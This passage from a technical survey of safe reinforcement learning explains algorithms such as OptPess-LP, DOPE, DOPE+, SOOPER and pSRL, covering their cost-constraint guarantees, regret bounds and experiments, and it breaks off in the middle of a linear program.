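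The methods so far count visits to individual states, which is impossible when states are continuous, because a race car is never in exactly the same position at the same speed twice. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the dynamics are smooth, so that similar actions in similar states have similar effects, apart from random noise. It also assumes that the learner knows how fast these effects can change from one state or action to another. The learner can then use what it learns in one state to estimate what will happen in nearby ones.

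The learner also needs a "policy prior", a conservative policy that meets the safety limit under every model the learner considers plausible at the start. This policy can come from recorded data, with a training penalty for straying from situations the data cover, or from a simulator, if its gap from reality has a known bound.

The SOOPER algorithm can switch to the prior policy mid-episode. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and the prior then finishes the episode. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6. Ignoring discounting, the agent takes the action if the estimate is 3, but switches to the prior if it is 5. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the prior takes over less often as the model improves.

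Between episodes, SOOPER trains its policy inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the prior would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior would still have earned. This rewards the agent for avoiding a takeover when it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to explore.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode meets the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that regret over $K$ episodes is of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt K$. $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and grows with $K$. The average regret falls to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $K^{1/7}$, which requires very smooth dynamics. Their theory covers discounted costs over an infinite horizon divided into episodes.

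They tested SOOPER in four settings, with five random seeds per experiment:

- In five simulated tasks, they trained the prior under altered dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the true ones. They estimated rewards and costs from 128 trajectories at a time. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks and did at least as well as every competing algorithm that also stayed safe.
- In a pole-balancing task, the agent saw only three stacked greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. It met the limit and came close to the optimal reward.
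- In a navigation task, the prior came from two million recorded transitions. SOOPER earned more than the other algorithms and remained safe.
- A real remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior came from a physics simulator. After training on the track, it earned roughly twice the prior's reward and met the safety limit throughout.

These experiments used groups of neural networks in place of the smooth functions in the theory, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The theorem doesn't cover this substitution, so the safety record on the car is an experimental result.

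### Starting without a safe policy

Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that has no safe policy but knows that one with cost $b_0<b$ exists. Their algorithm for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual, lets violations happen but keeps their total below a constant, however large $K$ is. It lowers the limit in episode $k$ from $b$ to $b-\epsilon_k$, where

$$\epsilon_k=5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\;\frac{L_k+1}{\sqrt{k\,L_k}},\qquad L_k=\ln\frac{16S^2AHk}{\delta}.$$

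Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, $\epsilon_k$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$. The learner picks the policy with the highest estimated reward minus $\lambda_k/\eta_k$ times its estimated cost, where $\eta_k=(b-b_0)H\sqrt k$. It then updates the weight on safety:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\hat V_c^{\pi_k}+\epsilon_k-b\big]_+ .$$

Including $\epsilon_k$ makes the weight keep rising until the estimated cost $\hat V_c^{\pi_k}$ is $\epsilon_k$ below the limit, instead of levelling off at the limit. The cost estimates are deliberately too low to encourage exploration, and their errors can add up to order $\sqrt K$. The $\epsilon_k$ also sum to order $\sqrt K$, with a constant large enough to cancel these errors. Backward induction computes each policy much faster than a linear program would.

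The constant is enormous, though. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a margin of 1 and $\delta=0.01$, $\epsilon_k$ starts near 150,000, although an episode's cost can't exceed 10. $\epsilon_k$ takes about 220 billion episodes to fall to half the margin, and only then can the proof rely on the lowered limit being achievable. The bound has to allow for all the violations that might occur before then. Actual violations may be far fewer, but the weight on safety starts at zero, so the first policy ignores safety. Safe episodes can also offset unsafe ones in the total, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular later episode is safe.

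Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for a learner that has neither a safe policy nor any cost figure. It goes through an estimation phase, in which violations can happen, and then learns safely. With one constraint, the phase is an ordinary learning problem whose aim is to make the safety cost as low as possible. With $n$ constraints, a second algorithm shifts attention to those with the least room to spare. The phase ends when the total cost so far is far enough below the limit to rule out luck. For limits on total cost per episode, its length is of order

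$$\frac{H^4S^2A+nH^2}{\zeta^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\zeta$ is the Slater constant. For the same sizes, with one constraint and $\zeta=1$, this is about 5 million episodes if the hidden factors are 1. An episode can exceed the limit by at most $H$, so the overshoots add up to at most 50 million. After the phase there are none, with high probability, and no episode offsets another in this count.

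The new baseline picks one of the phase's policies at random, and its safety margin is at least $\zeta/2$. But as with the coin toss in S-OPS, the margin holds only on average over the draw, so the agent may end up following an unsafe policy from early in training. To ensure that the policy it actually follows is safe, the learner would need to discard the early policies and check the rest.

### Does a baseline assume away the hardest part?

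Methods with a baseline need someone else to supply a safe policy, and finding one in an unknown environment is arguably the hardest part of the problem. Li and colleagues answer that strictly safe policies are often available in practice, such as a rule-based driving controller that puts collision avoidance first and enforces strict speed limits. Simão and colleagues make a similar case for the abstract model, arguing that nobody should deploy a learning agent without thoroughly understanding what makes it unsafe.

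A controller can be cautious without anyone having measured its risk. Showing with 99% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of episodes takes 459 runs without a failure. For a limit of 0.01%, it takes about 46,000. If the policy is unsafe, these tests cause the harm they were meant to rule out. A simulator can replace some of them, but only to the extent that someone can vouch for its accuracy. Someone also had to obtain the two million transitions used for one of SOOPER's priors.

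Still, a learner that starts with a baseline has plenty to learn, because the baseline can be a poor policy. The one in the five-state example earns 58% of the optimum, and the race car started from a poor baseline and doubled its reward. The assumption that the learner has a baseline is also hard to replace. No method can guarantee a safe first episode without some outside knowledge, and the known ways of learning a baseline from scratch may take millions of episodes.

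The objection is therefore strongest in places where nobody has operated before. An estimation phase may be acceptable there if a violation means a few seconds of excess radio power, but if it means a crash, the learner has to wait until someone finds a safe policy by other means.

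## How can a learner explore while every episode stays within the cost limit?

A learner can estimate the transition kernel by counting transitions, with a margin of error that narrows as the counts grow. In the main methods for episode-wise safety, the learner assumes the highest plausible values for both uncertain rewards and uncertain safety costs. Assuming high rewards leads it to look for better policies, while assuming high costs restricts it to policies that would be safe even if its cost estimates were too low.

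### What goes wrong with optimism alone

OptCMDP, which Efroni and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses optimistic estimates of rewards, safety costs and transitions. Before each episode, it raises every estimated reward and lowers every estimated safety cost by its margin of error. It then finds the policy and plausible transition kernel that together give the highest predicted reward within the cost limit. Because the true kernel is very probably among the plausible ones, this prediction is very probably at least as high as the reward the best safe policy earns. If the chosen policy earns less than predicted, the new data correct the estimates that were too high.

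The same optimism breaks the safety limit. Suppose the warehouse cart's risk estimates happen to be right, at 0.1 for the long aisle and 0.3 for the short one, each with a margin of error $w$. If the cart takes the short aisle with probability $x$, its true cost is $0.1+0.2x$, but the program counts it as $w$ lower. The program uses up the whole limit on its own figures:

$$0.1+0.2x-w=0.2,\qquad\text{so the true cost is}\qquad 0.1+0.2x=0.2+w .$$

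Every trip therefore exceeds the limit by $w$, or by 0.1 if $w$ is above 0.1, because the cart then always takes the short aisle. Since $w$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, the overshoots add up to order $\sqrt K$, the same order as Efroni and colleagues' regret bound.

If the cart adds $w$ to its cost estimates instead of subtracting it, its true cost becomes $0.2-w$ and every trip is safe. But the cart's reward is 0.4 plus twice its cost, so the estimation error now causes a regret of $2w$ per trip instead of violations.

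### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu and colleagues built OptPess-LP on this change of sign. The learner starts with the limit $b$, a baseline policy $\pi_0$ and the baseline's cost $b_0$. Let $V_c^{\pi}(P)$ stand for the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if the kernel is $P$. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

1. It estimates the kernel, the rewards and the costs from counts and averages, separately for each step of the episode. These estimates are $\hat P$, $\hat r$ and $\hat c$.
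2. It computes a confidence radius for each state, action and step,
$$\beta_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{Z}{\max\{N_h(s,a),1\}}},\qquad Z=\ln\frac{16S^2AHK}{\delta}.$$
With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated reward, cost and transition probability stays within its radius of the truth for the whole run.
3. It raises the cost estimates to $\bar c=\hat c+(1+HS)\,\beta$.
4. It raises the reward estimates to $\bar r=\hat r+\alpha\beta$, where
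$$\alpha=1+HS+\frac{4H(1+HS)}{b-b_0}.$$
5. It computes the baseline's cost from the raised estimates. If $V_{\bar c}^{\pi_0}(\hat P)\ge (b+b_0)/2$, it runs the baseline. Otherwise it solves
$$\max_\pi V_{\bar r}^{\pi}(\hat P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\bar c}^{\pi}(\hat P)\le b$$
and runs the solution.

The last program is the ordinary linear program for a known kernel, with the estimated kernel and the adjusted rewards and costs put in.

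The surcharge on the costs is $\beta$ for the error in the estimated cost plus $HS\beta$ for the error in the estimated transition kernel. The second term is $HS\beta$ because each of the $S$ transition probabilities may be off by $\beta$, and the cost of the rest of the episode is at most $H$.

The learner needs a rule for when to leave the baseline because the surcharges are large at first. They make the baseline appear unsafe in the learner's own estimates, although the learner knows from outside information that it is safe. Once the baseline's raised cost falls below the midpoint between $b_0$ and $b$, the baseline is a solution to the program, and at least half of the safety margin is left for policies that differ from it.

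### Why uncertain costs call for a larger reward bonus

Pessimism about costs can exclude the best policy. In the warehouse with three aisles, the middle one earns 0.9 and has a risk of 0.1. The cart has accurate estimates for the long and short aisles but has tried the middle one only a few times. Its estimates for the middle aisle are correct but have a margin of error of 0.4, so it has to treat the risk there as 0.5.

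The best safe policy splits its trips evenly between the middle and short aisles and earns 0.95. On the cart's figures, this policy costs $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.3=0.4$, twice the limit. The cart could still take the middle aisle on a quarter of its trips and the long aisle on the rest, at an apparent cost of exactly 0.2. If it adds only the margin of error to the middle aisle's reward, this mixture appears to earn

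$$0.25\times(0.9+0.4)+0.75\times0.6=0.775 .$$

An even split between the long and short aisles earns 0.8, so the program selects that split. The cart never enters the middle aisle again, so the estimate for that aisle never improves.

A larger bonus prevents this. To find out how large it must be, suppose the best policy's raised cost is $b+\Delta$, which is above the limit. Imagine that the learner tosses a weighted coin before the episode, follows the best policy with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise follows the baseline. The baseline's raised cost is at most $(b+b_0)/2$, so the mixture meets the limit if

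$$\gamma=\frac{b-b_0}{b-b_0+2\Delta}.$$

In the worst case the baseline earns nothing, and the mixture earns only a share $\gamma$ of the best policy's reward $V_r^{\pi^\star}$. To make the mixture look at least as good as the best policy, the bonus has to raise the best policy's predicted reward by

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V_r^{\pi^\star}=\frac{2\Delta}{b-b_0}\,V_r^{\pi^\star}\le\frac{2H\Delta}{b-b_0}.$$

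The overestimate $\Delta$ can be up to twice the cost surcharge, which gives the term $4H(1+HS)/(b-b_0)$ in $\alpha$. The learner never has to compute the mixture, because some ordinary policy has the same occupancy measure and the linear program already includes that policy in its search.

For the cart, the safety margin is 0.1 and the reward is at most 1, so a bonus of 20 times the margin of error is enough. The bonus raises the middle aisle's apparent reward to $0.9+20\times0.4=8.9$, and the cart takes that aisle on a quarter of its trips. As the cart learns, the bonus and the surcharge shrink, which lets the cart take the aisle more often.

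### Why the policies are safe

Suppose all the estimates are within their radii. For any policy, the difference between the predicted and the true cost is then

$$V_{\bar c}^{\pi}(\hat P)-V_c^{\pi}(P)=\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat P}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[(\bar c_h-c_h)(s_h,a_h)+\sum_{s'}(\hat P_h-P_h)(s'|s_h,a_h)\,V_{c,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is at least $HS\beta$, because one $\beta$ of the surcharge covers the cost error. The second term is at least $-HS\beta$, so their sum is never negative at any step, and the true cost never exceeds the predicted one. A policy that meets the limit under the learner's estimates therefore also meets it in the true process.

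The argument covers all policies at once. This is necessary because the program searches for policies with low predicted costs, and a guarantee for one policy fixed in advance wouldn't cover the policy the program selects. The argument doesn't apply to OptPess-PrimalDual, which lowers its cost estimates.

### Why the regret grows as $\sqrt K$

The regret comes from two sources, the episodes on the baseline and the rewards that the program overestimates afterwards.

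During the baseline phase, the baseline's raised cost exceeds its true cost by at least $(b-b_0)/2$ in every episode. But the surcharges shrink with each visit, so over $K'$ baseline episodes they add up to only about $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK'}$. The two facts are compatible only if

$$K'\,\frac{b-b_0}{2}\;\lesssim\; H^2\sqrt{S^3AK'},\qquad\text{so}\qquad K'\lesssim\frac{4H^4S^3A}{(b-b_0)^2}.$$

The length of the phase therefore depends on $K$ only through logarithmic factors, and each of its episodes loses at most $H$ in reward.

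After that phase, the larger bonus ensures that the predicted reward of the chosen policy is at least the true reward of the best safe policy. The regret of an episode is then at most the amount by which the learner overestimates its own reward, which is roughly $\alpha$ times the radii along the trajectory. The $n$th visit to a state and action has a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt N$ is at most $2\sqrt N$. The total is largest if the learner spreads its visits evenly. Each of the $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step then receives $K/(SA)$ visits, and the radii add up to

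$$SAH\cdot2\sqrt{\frac{K}{SA}}=2H\sqrt{SAK},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Multiplying by $\alpha$, which is of order $H^2S/(b-b_0)$, gives Liu and colleagues' regret bound of order $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/(b-b_0)$.

### DOPE and its experiments

OptPess-LP adds such large surcharges to its cost estimates that the baseline phase can last longer than any realistic experiment. Suppose there are 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, with a cost limit of 1, a baseline cost of 0.2, $\delta=0.01$ and a planned run of a billion episodes. Suppose also that the environment is perfectly predictable and the baseline visits the same ten states every episode, which shrinks its confidence radii fastest. The surcharge after $n$ episodes is then about $611/\sqrt n$ per step. The learner may not leave the baseline until the surcharge falls to 0.04 per step, which takes about 230 million episodes.

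Bura and colleagues saw this when they implemented OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues had published without experiments. The algorithm kept choosing the baseline policy for long stretches, so its regret grew linearly. DOPE, the algorithm Bura and colleagues developed, differs from OptPess-LP in two ways.

The first change is a radius that depends on how variable a transition is:

$$\beta^p_h(s,a,s')=\sqrt{\frac{4\hat P_h(s'|s,a)\,(1-\hat P_h(s'|s,a))\,L}{N_h(s,a)}}+\frac{14L}{3N_h(s,a)},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2SAHK}{\delta}.$$

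If an action in a given state has always led to the same next state, the square-root term is zero and the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. The amount added to the cost is $H$ times the sum of these radii over all next states, plus a radius for the cost itself. In the predictable example, DOPE's program is sure to have a solution after about 300,000 baseline episodes.

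DOPE also restores OptCMDP's optimism about the kernel. It chooses a policy and a plausible kernel together to maximize expected reward, while requiring the raised costs to meet the limit under that kernel. The increase in costs is large enough to cover the difference in expected cost between the chosen kernel and the true one, so the policy stays safe.

DOPE's regret bound is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt S$. In the proof, this improvement comes from the radius. The square roots of the transition probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt S$ over all next states, whereas OptPess-LP's bound counts the same radius $S$ times. Bura and colleagues instead credit DOPE's performance to its double optimism, about rewards and about the kernel.

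The experiments compared the algorithms over 20 runs in two small environments, using the cost functions and confidence intervals from the original papers. The baseline was the best policy for a cost limit one fifth of the real one.

- **Three states in a circle.** At each of six steps the agent moves on or stays put. Staying has a safety cost of 1 and brings a reward equal to the state's number, and the limit is 3. (Bura and colleagues call the state's number a cost to minimise, but always moving would then be both optimal and safe, so they presumably treat it as a reward.) The best safe policy stays three times in state 3 and earns 9, while the baseline earns 1.8.
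- **Media streaming.** A wireless station fills a buffer that holds 20 packets. A packet arrives with probability 0.9 under the fast service and 0.1 under the slow one. The aim is to keep the buffer from running empty over ten steps, using the fast service at most five times on average.

DOPE and OptPess-LP had no violations in either environment, while OptCMDP had many. OptPess-LP had high regret in both. In the streaming task, DOPE's regret rose linearly during the baseline phase and then slowed to a $\sqrt K$ pattern, while OptPess-LP's was still linear. AlwaysSafe needs separable safety features, so it could run only in the first environment. It was safe there, but neither of its two versions reached $\sqrt K$ regret in the episodes shown.

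A less cautious baseline lowered DOPE's regret only slightly. The results are good evidence that DOPE stops using the baseline policy sooner than OptPess-LP does. They don't show how much of the gain comes from kernel optimism, because no experiment tested DOPE with the smaller surcharges but without kernel optimism.

### A tighter estimate of the kernel's effect

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) further reduced the margin added to the estimated cost. DOPE assumes that a wrongly predicted transition at any step could change the cost of the rest of the episode by as much as $H$. This can't be true of every step at once, because the whole episode costs between 0 and $H$.

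Their algorithm, DOPE+, uses this through the law of total variance. The relevant quantity at each step is the variance, across possible next states, of the expected cost of the rest of the episode. Bounding each step separately allows a variance of $H^2$ per step, or $H^3$ in total. Yu and colleagues prove that the variances add up to at most $2H^2$. The average variance per step is then at most $2H$, so the typical variation is of order $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$. The regret bound improves by the same factor of $\sqrt H$, to order $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/(b-b_0)$.

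The gain is small for short episodes. The main term of the new surcharge has a coefficient of $8\sqrt H$ in place of $2H$, which is an improvement only for episodes of more than 16 steps. The surcharge also includes a term of about

$$\frac{10^4H^2S^2\,\ln^2(HSAK/\delta)}{N}.$$

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a 30-step version of the three-state problem, using five runs of 200,000 episodes. DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm exceeded the cost limit. With the theorem's constants, however, this term would still exceed 100,000 per step at the end of the run, although an episode can cost at most 30. The program would therefore never have had a solution, so the experiment must have used smaller constants, which the safety theorem does not cover.

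They also found a gap in the analysis of DOPE. Its proof assumes that the surcharge never rises, but a surprising transition can raise it. If an action has led to the same state 100 times and then leads somewhere else, the estimated variance jumps from zero, and the surcharge rises with it. If this happens after the baseline phase has ended, the program may have no solution. Yu and colleagues propose a surcharge that depends only on the number of visits. This repairs the proof but loses the original surcharge's advantage in predictable environments, where the baseline phase grows from 300,000 episodes to about 80 million. A learner could instead keep the original surcharge and stay safe by checking the program before each episode and returning to the baseline whenever it has no solution.

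### Solving a program before every episode

All these algorithms solve a new linear program before each episode once they have left the baseline. For OptPess-LP the program has one variable for each state, action and step. OptCMDP, DOPE and DOPE+ also choose a kernel, which makes the program larger. Its variables are

$$z_h(s,a,s')=q_h(s,a)\,P_h(s'|s,a),$$

the probabilities of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and then landing in $s'$. In this form, the requirement that each transition probability stay within its radius is linear:

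$$(\hat P-\beta^p)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y)\;\le\; z_h(s,a,s')\;\le\;(\hat P+\beta^p)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y).$$

With 100 states, the program has 100 times as many variables as OptPess-LP's. Efroni and colleagues had already described OptCMDP-bonus, a version of OptCMDP that needs less computation. It keeps the estimated kernel and accounts for its uncertainty by adjusting the rewards and costs. Its program is smaller, but its regret bound has a much larger constant term.

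*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) left DOPE out of one experiment for this reason. The environment had 100 states, 3 actions and 4 steps, and the paper calculated that the program's matrices would need at least $10^{10}$ entries. More than 99.9% of those entries would be zero, so a solver that stores only the nonzero entries might manage a single program, but solving one before each of many thousands of episodes would still be slow.

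The safety proof doesn't require the learner to solve a new program every episode. If the estimates are within their radii, a policy that has met the limit once in the learner's calculations is safe however often the learner repeats it. Solving the program less often would therefore affect only the regret.

### Environments with too many states to count

Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, extends episode-wise safety to linear CMDPs with $d$ known features. It estimates the expected value of the next state by regression on past transitions, rather than by counting visits to individual states. Its margin of error is small wherever the features resemble those it has already seen.

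A linear program over states is out of the question here, so the learner searches over a single number, the weight $\lambda$ on safety. For each $\lambda$ it works backwards from the last step and sets

$$\pi_h(a|s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{\bar Q_{r,h}(s,a)-\lambda\,\bar Q_{c,h}(s,a)}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $\bar Q_r$ is an optimistic estimate of the reward to come, including the extra exploration bonus, and $\bar Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come. This is a softmax policy. It favours actions with high scores but gives every action some probability, and a small $\kappa$ makes the preference sharper.

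With ordinary penalties, the cart switched abruptly between aisles at $\lambda=2$, but the softmax makes this change gradual. With $\kappa=0.01$, a softmax policy takes the short aisle with probability 0.5 at $\lambda=2$ and 0.27 at $\lambda=2.05$. If the margin of error on the costs is 0.05, the cart can take the short aisle on at most a quarter of its trips, and the policy reaches that fraction at $\lambda\approx2.055$.

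The learner finds the weight $\lambda$ by bisection. It first tries a very large $\lambda$, which gives the most cautious policy of this kind. If that policy's pessimistic cost is above the limit, the learner runs the baseline. If the pessimistic cost at $\lambda=0$ is within the limit, it uses $\lambda=0$. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the interval between a weight whose pessimistic cost is above the limit and one whose pessimistic cost is within it, then runs the policy for the last weight found to be within the limit.

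With exact values, a larger $\lambda$ always makes the policy safer. With estimated values it may not, but the learner still runs only policies that have passed the test, so safety doesn't depend on this property. A tiny change in $\lambda$ can change the estimated cost by a factor of order $(KH)^H$, which is $10^{70}$ for a million episodes of ten steps. Searching evenly spaced weights would therefore take far too long, but bisection needs only about 230 halvings. The computing time doesn't depend on the number of states.

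The new rule for using the baseline replaces both DOPE's fixed baseline phase and OptPess-LP's midpoint test. Kitamura and colleagues show that the learner uses the baseline only while its estimate of the baseline's cost is still uncertain, and that the number of such episodes grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Their analysis covers only one safety constraint and assumes that every episode starts in the same state and that rewards and costs are known. They say that extending it to unknown rewards and costs is straightforward.

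Kitamura and colleagues tested the algorithm with ten random seeds in random environments with 5 states, a streaming task with 6 states, and linear environments with 100 states and 5 features. It never broke the limit, and it stopped using the baseline after about 10,000 episodes. An earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs, which bounds the sum of overshoots, kept breaking the limit. Kitamura and colleagues chose the size of the bonuses by hand, so the theorem does not guarantee the zero violations seen in these experiments.

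### The bounds and the safety margin

The table gives each bound up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $m=b-b_0$ is the safety margin. The last column gives the number of episodes needed for the leading term of the regret bound to fall to an average of 1 per episode, where the maximum possible regret is 10 per episode. The calculation assumes 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 0.8, and sets the constants and logarithmic factors to 1.

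| Algorithm | Regret | Sum of overshoots | Episodes on the baseline | Episodes until the bound averages 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | None | 5 million |
| OptPess-LP | $H^3S^{1.5}\sqrt{AK}/m$ | 0 | $H^4S^3A/\min\{m,m^2\}$ | 7.8 billion |
| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/m$ | 0 | $H^4S^2A/m^2$ | 780 million |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/m$ | 0 | $H^3S^2A/m^2$ | 78 million |
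| OPSE-LCMDP | $H^4d^{2.5}\sqrt K/m$ | 0 | $d^3H^4/m^2$ | 490 billion with 5 features |
| Lower bound without a safety limit | $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$ | | | 50,000 |

Efroni and colleagues state their bound in terms of the number of possible transitions. The table uses Bura and colleagues' conversion of this bound; Liu and colleagues' conversion has $S^{1.5}$ in place of $S$.

The figure for DOPE+ is too optimistic because it leaves out a term in the bound, $H^5S^3A/m^2$, that doesn't grow with $K$. With that term included, the bound takes about 1.1 billion episodes to fall to 1. All these figures are worst-case guarantees, and actual regret can be far lower.

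Every safe algorithm learns more slowly when the safety margin is small. Cutting the margin from 0.8 to 0.08 makes DOPE's baseline phase 100 times as long and its regret bound 10 times as large, so DOPE needs 100 times as many episodes to reach the same bound on average regret.

Part of this loss may come from the algorithms. The factor $H/m$ is a worst-case estimate of how much reward an extra unit of permitted cost could bring. For the cart with two aisles, the best safe policy earns 0.2 more reward than the baseline and incurs 0.1 more cost, so an extra unit of cost brings 2 units of reward. The formula instead gives $H/m=2/0.1=20$, which makes the bonus too large and keeps the cart exploring longer than it needs to.

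The learner could also find a better baseline during learning. Once it has certified a policy with a lower cost than the original baseline, it has a larger margin. But the bonuses in all four safe algorithms still depend on the original margin.

Kitamura and colleagues report that a constant term of order $1/m^2$ is unavoidable, citing a lower bound that Pacchiano and colleagues proved for the one-step problem. The bounds for all known safe algorithms also have a factor of $1/m$ in front of $\sqrt K$, and it is an open question whether a better algorithm could avoid this factor. If the margin is a fixed share of the horizon, such as $H/2$, the factor $H/m$ is a constant, and the DOPE+ bound is within a factor of about $\sqrt S$ of the lower bound for learning without a safety limit.

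## How is safety learned when episodes end at a goal or a forbidden state?

Many tasks have no fixed number of steps. A delivery robot's trip, for example, ends when it reaches its destination or falls down a staircase. For such tasks, Mazumdar and colleagues limit the probability of ending in a forbidden state instead of limiting an expected cost. Their algorithms, pSRL and ER-pSRL, combine this limit with DOPE's mix of optimism and pessimism.

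### From a probability to a sum of risks

Let $E$ be the set of goal states and $U$ the set of forbidden states, and call all other states ordinary. Let $\tau_E$ and $\tau_U$ be the times at which the agent first enters each set. The safety function is the probability of a bad ending under policy $\pi$:

$$F^{\pi}(s)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(\tau_U<\tau_E\,\big|\,s_0=s\big).$$

Despite its name, it is low for safe policies. A policy is $p$-safe if $F^{\pi}(s_0)\le p$ for the starting state $s_0$.

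A linear program needs this probability as a sum over states and actions. To get one, split the bad endings by the step at which they happen. The agent can enter $U$ for the first time just after step $t$ only if it is still among the ordinary states at step $t$, and it then does so with the one-step risk $\kappa(s_t,a_t)$. An episode can't have two first entries, so the probabilities add up:

$$F^{\pi}(s_0)=\sum_{t\ge0}\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\mathbb 1\{t<\tau\}\,\kappa(s_t,a_t)\big]=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\kappa(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

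where $\tau$ is the time at which the agent first enters either set.

Under the baseline in the five-state example, each visit to state 2 or 3 has a risk of 0.08, and the agent averages $0.5+0.59=1.09$ such visits per episode. The product is again 0.0872. The published figure of 0.116 is harmless because it only makes the exploration bonus about 7.5% larger than necessary.

The safety function also satisfies a recursion like that of an ordinary value function:

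$$F^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[\kappa(s,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{ordinary}}P(s'|s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

Wisniewski and Bujorianu show that applying this formula repeatedly converges to the right probabilities from any starting guess. Choosing the lowest-risk action in each round produces the safest policy. In the five-state example, that policy has no risk, so the Slater constant is 0.5.

They also propose a stricter condition that a planner can check one state at a time. In every ordinary state, the chance of entering $U$ at the next step may be at most $p/(1-p)$ times the chance of reaching the goal. The same bound then holds for the whole episode, which makes the policy $p$-safe. Their lemma describes the condition as necessary, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. The best safe policy in the five-state example violates the condition, because its action in state 3 is four times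 as likely to enter $U$ as to reach the goal, and $p=0.5$ allows a ratio of at most 1. The best policy that meets the condition earns 0.377, about 5% less than the best safe policy.

### Why the ending is random

Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) argue that a safety limit needs a stopping time. The earlier definition they consider limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each moment of a process that runs forever. If the agent enters an unsafe state with the same probability $x > 0$ at every step, it first does so at step $t$ with probability $(1-x)^{t-1}x$. These probabilities add up to 1, so a violation is eventually certain. With a risk of 1% per step, the agent has a 63% chance of a violation within 100 steps and is almost certain to have one within 1,000.

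This is right for a constant risk per step. But their lemma extends the claim to every policy that meets the momentary limit with some risk, which doesn't follow. They assume the agent can't leave the unsafe state, so the probability of being there at step $t$ is the probability of having entered it by then. If that probability stays below 5% at every step, the chance of ever entering is also at most 5%.

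A better argument against a fixed horizon is that a robot can meet the safety limit by delaying a risk. If the limit covers only the first 20 steps, the robot can wait 20 steps and then cross the stairs. A limit on the whole trip prevents this because the risk counts whenever the robot takes it.

This setting can still be converted to one with a fixed horizon if no episode can last longer than $T_{\max}$ steps. The agent stays put after reaching $E$ or $U$ until step $T_{\max}$, and the regret proof of Mazumdar and colleagues uses this construction. The remaining difference is that they assume the same transition probabilities at every step, so the learner can pool all its visits to a state, whereas DOPE keeps separate counts for each step.

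### Episodes without a maximum length

The bound $T_{\max}$ does not follow from episodes being "finite almost surely", as the example of the robot with a 10% chance of finishing at each step showed. It is a separate assumption, although the 2024 paper presents it as the meaning of that phrase.

Even the five-state example would lose its maximum length if each action in state 1 left the agent where it is with probability 0.1.

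If an agent can leave an ordinary state and later return to it, some policy has a positive probability of repeating that loop any number of times. With finitely many states, a maximum episode length that holds for every policy therefore means that no ordinary state can occur twice in an episode. The original five-state example meets this condition because the agent can only move from state 1 to 2 to 3 and takes at most three steps. A warehouse robot that can turn round doesn't meet it, because the robot can return to an earlier state.

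The baseline doesn't need a maximum episode length, however, because a bound $M$ on the average length can replace $T_{\max}$ in its formula. Its risk is an expected sum over the steps of the episode, so it is at most the largest one-step risk times the expected number of steps. The robot with a 10% chance of finishing at each step takes 10 steps on average. With $p=0.05$ and a safe action that has no risk, the baseline has to take that action with probability at least $1-0.05/10=0.995$.

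The regret bounds use $T_{\max}$ in more places. One could repair them with a time limit that episodes almost never reach, such as 132 steps for this robot, which fewer than one in a million of its episodes exceed. The designer would need to know something about the environment to choose the limit, and the proof would have to account for the episodes that the limit cuts off.

### How pSRL chooses a policy

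pSRL stands for "$p$-safe reinforcement learning". When forbidden states end the episode, it does the following before each episode:

1. It estimates the transition kernel $\hat P_k$ from its visit counts.
2. It gives each transition a confidence radius $\epsilon_k(s,a,s')$. The formula is DOPE's, with pooled counts and $L=\ln(2SAK/\delta)$. The sum of these radii over all next states is $\hat\epsilon_k(s,a)$.
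3. It looks for the occupancy measure $q$ and the kernel $\tilde P$ that solve

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q\ge0,\ \tilde P}\quad&\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)+\frac{4T_{\max}}{p-p_s}\,\hat\epsilon_k(s,a)\Big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad&\text{the flow constraints under }\tilde P,\\
&|\tilde P(s'|s,a)-\hat P_k(s'|s,a)|\le\epsilon_k(s,a,s')\ \text{ for every transition},\\
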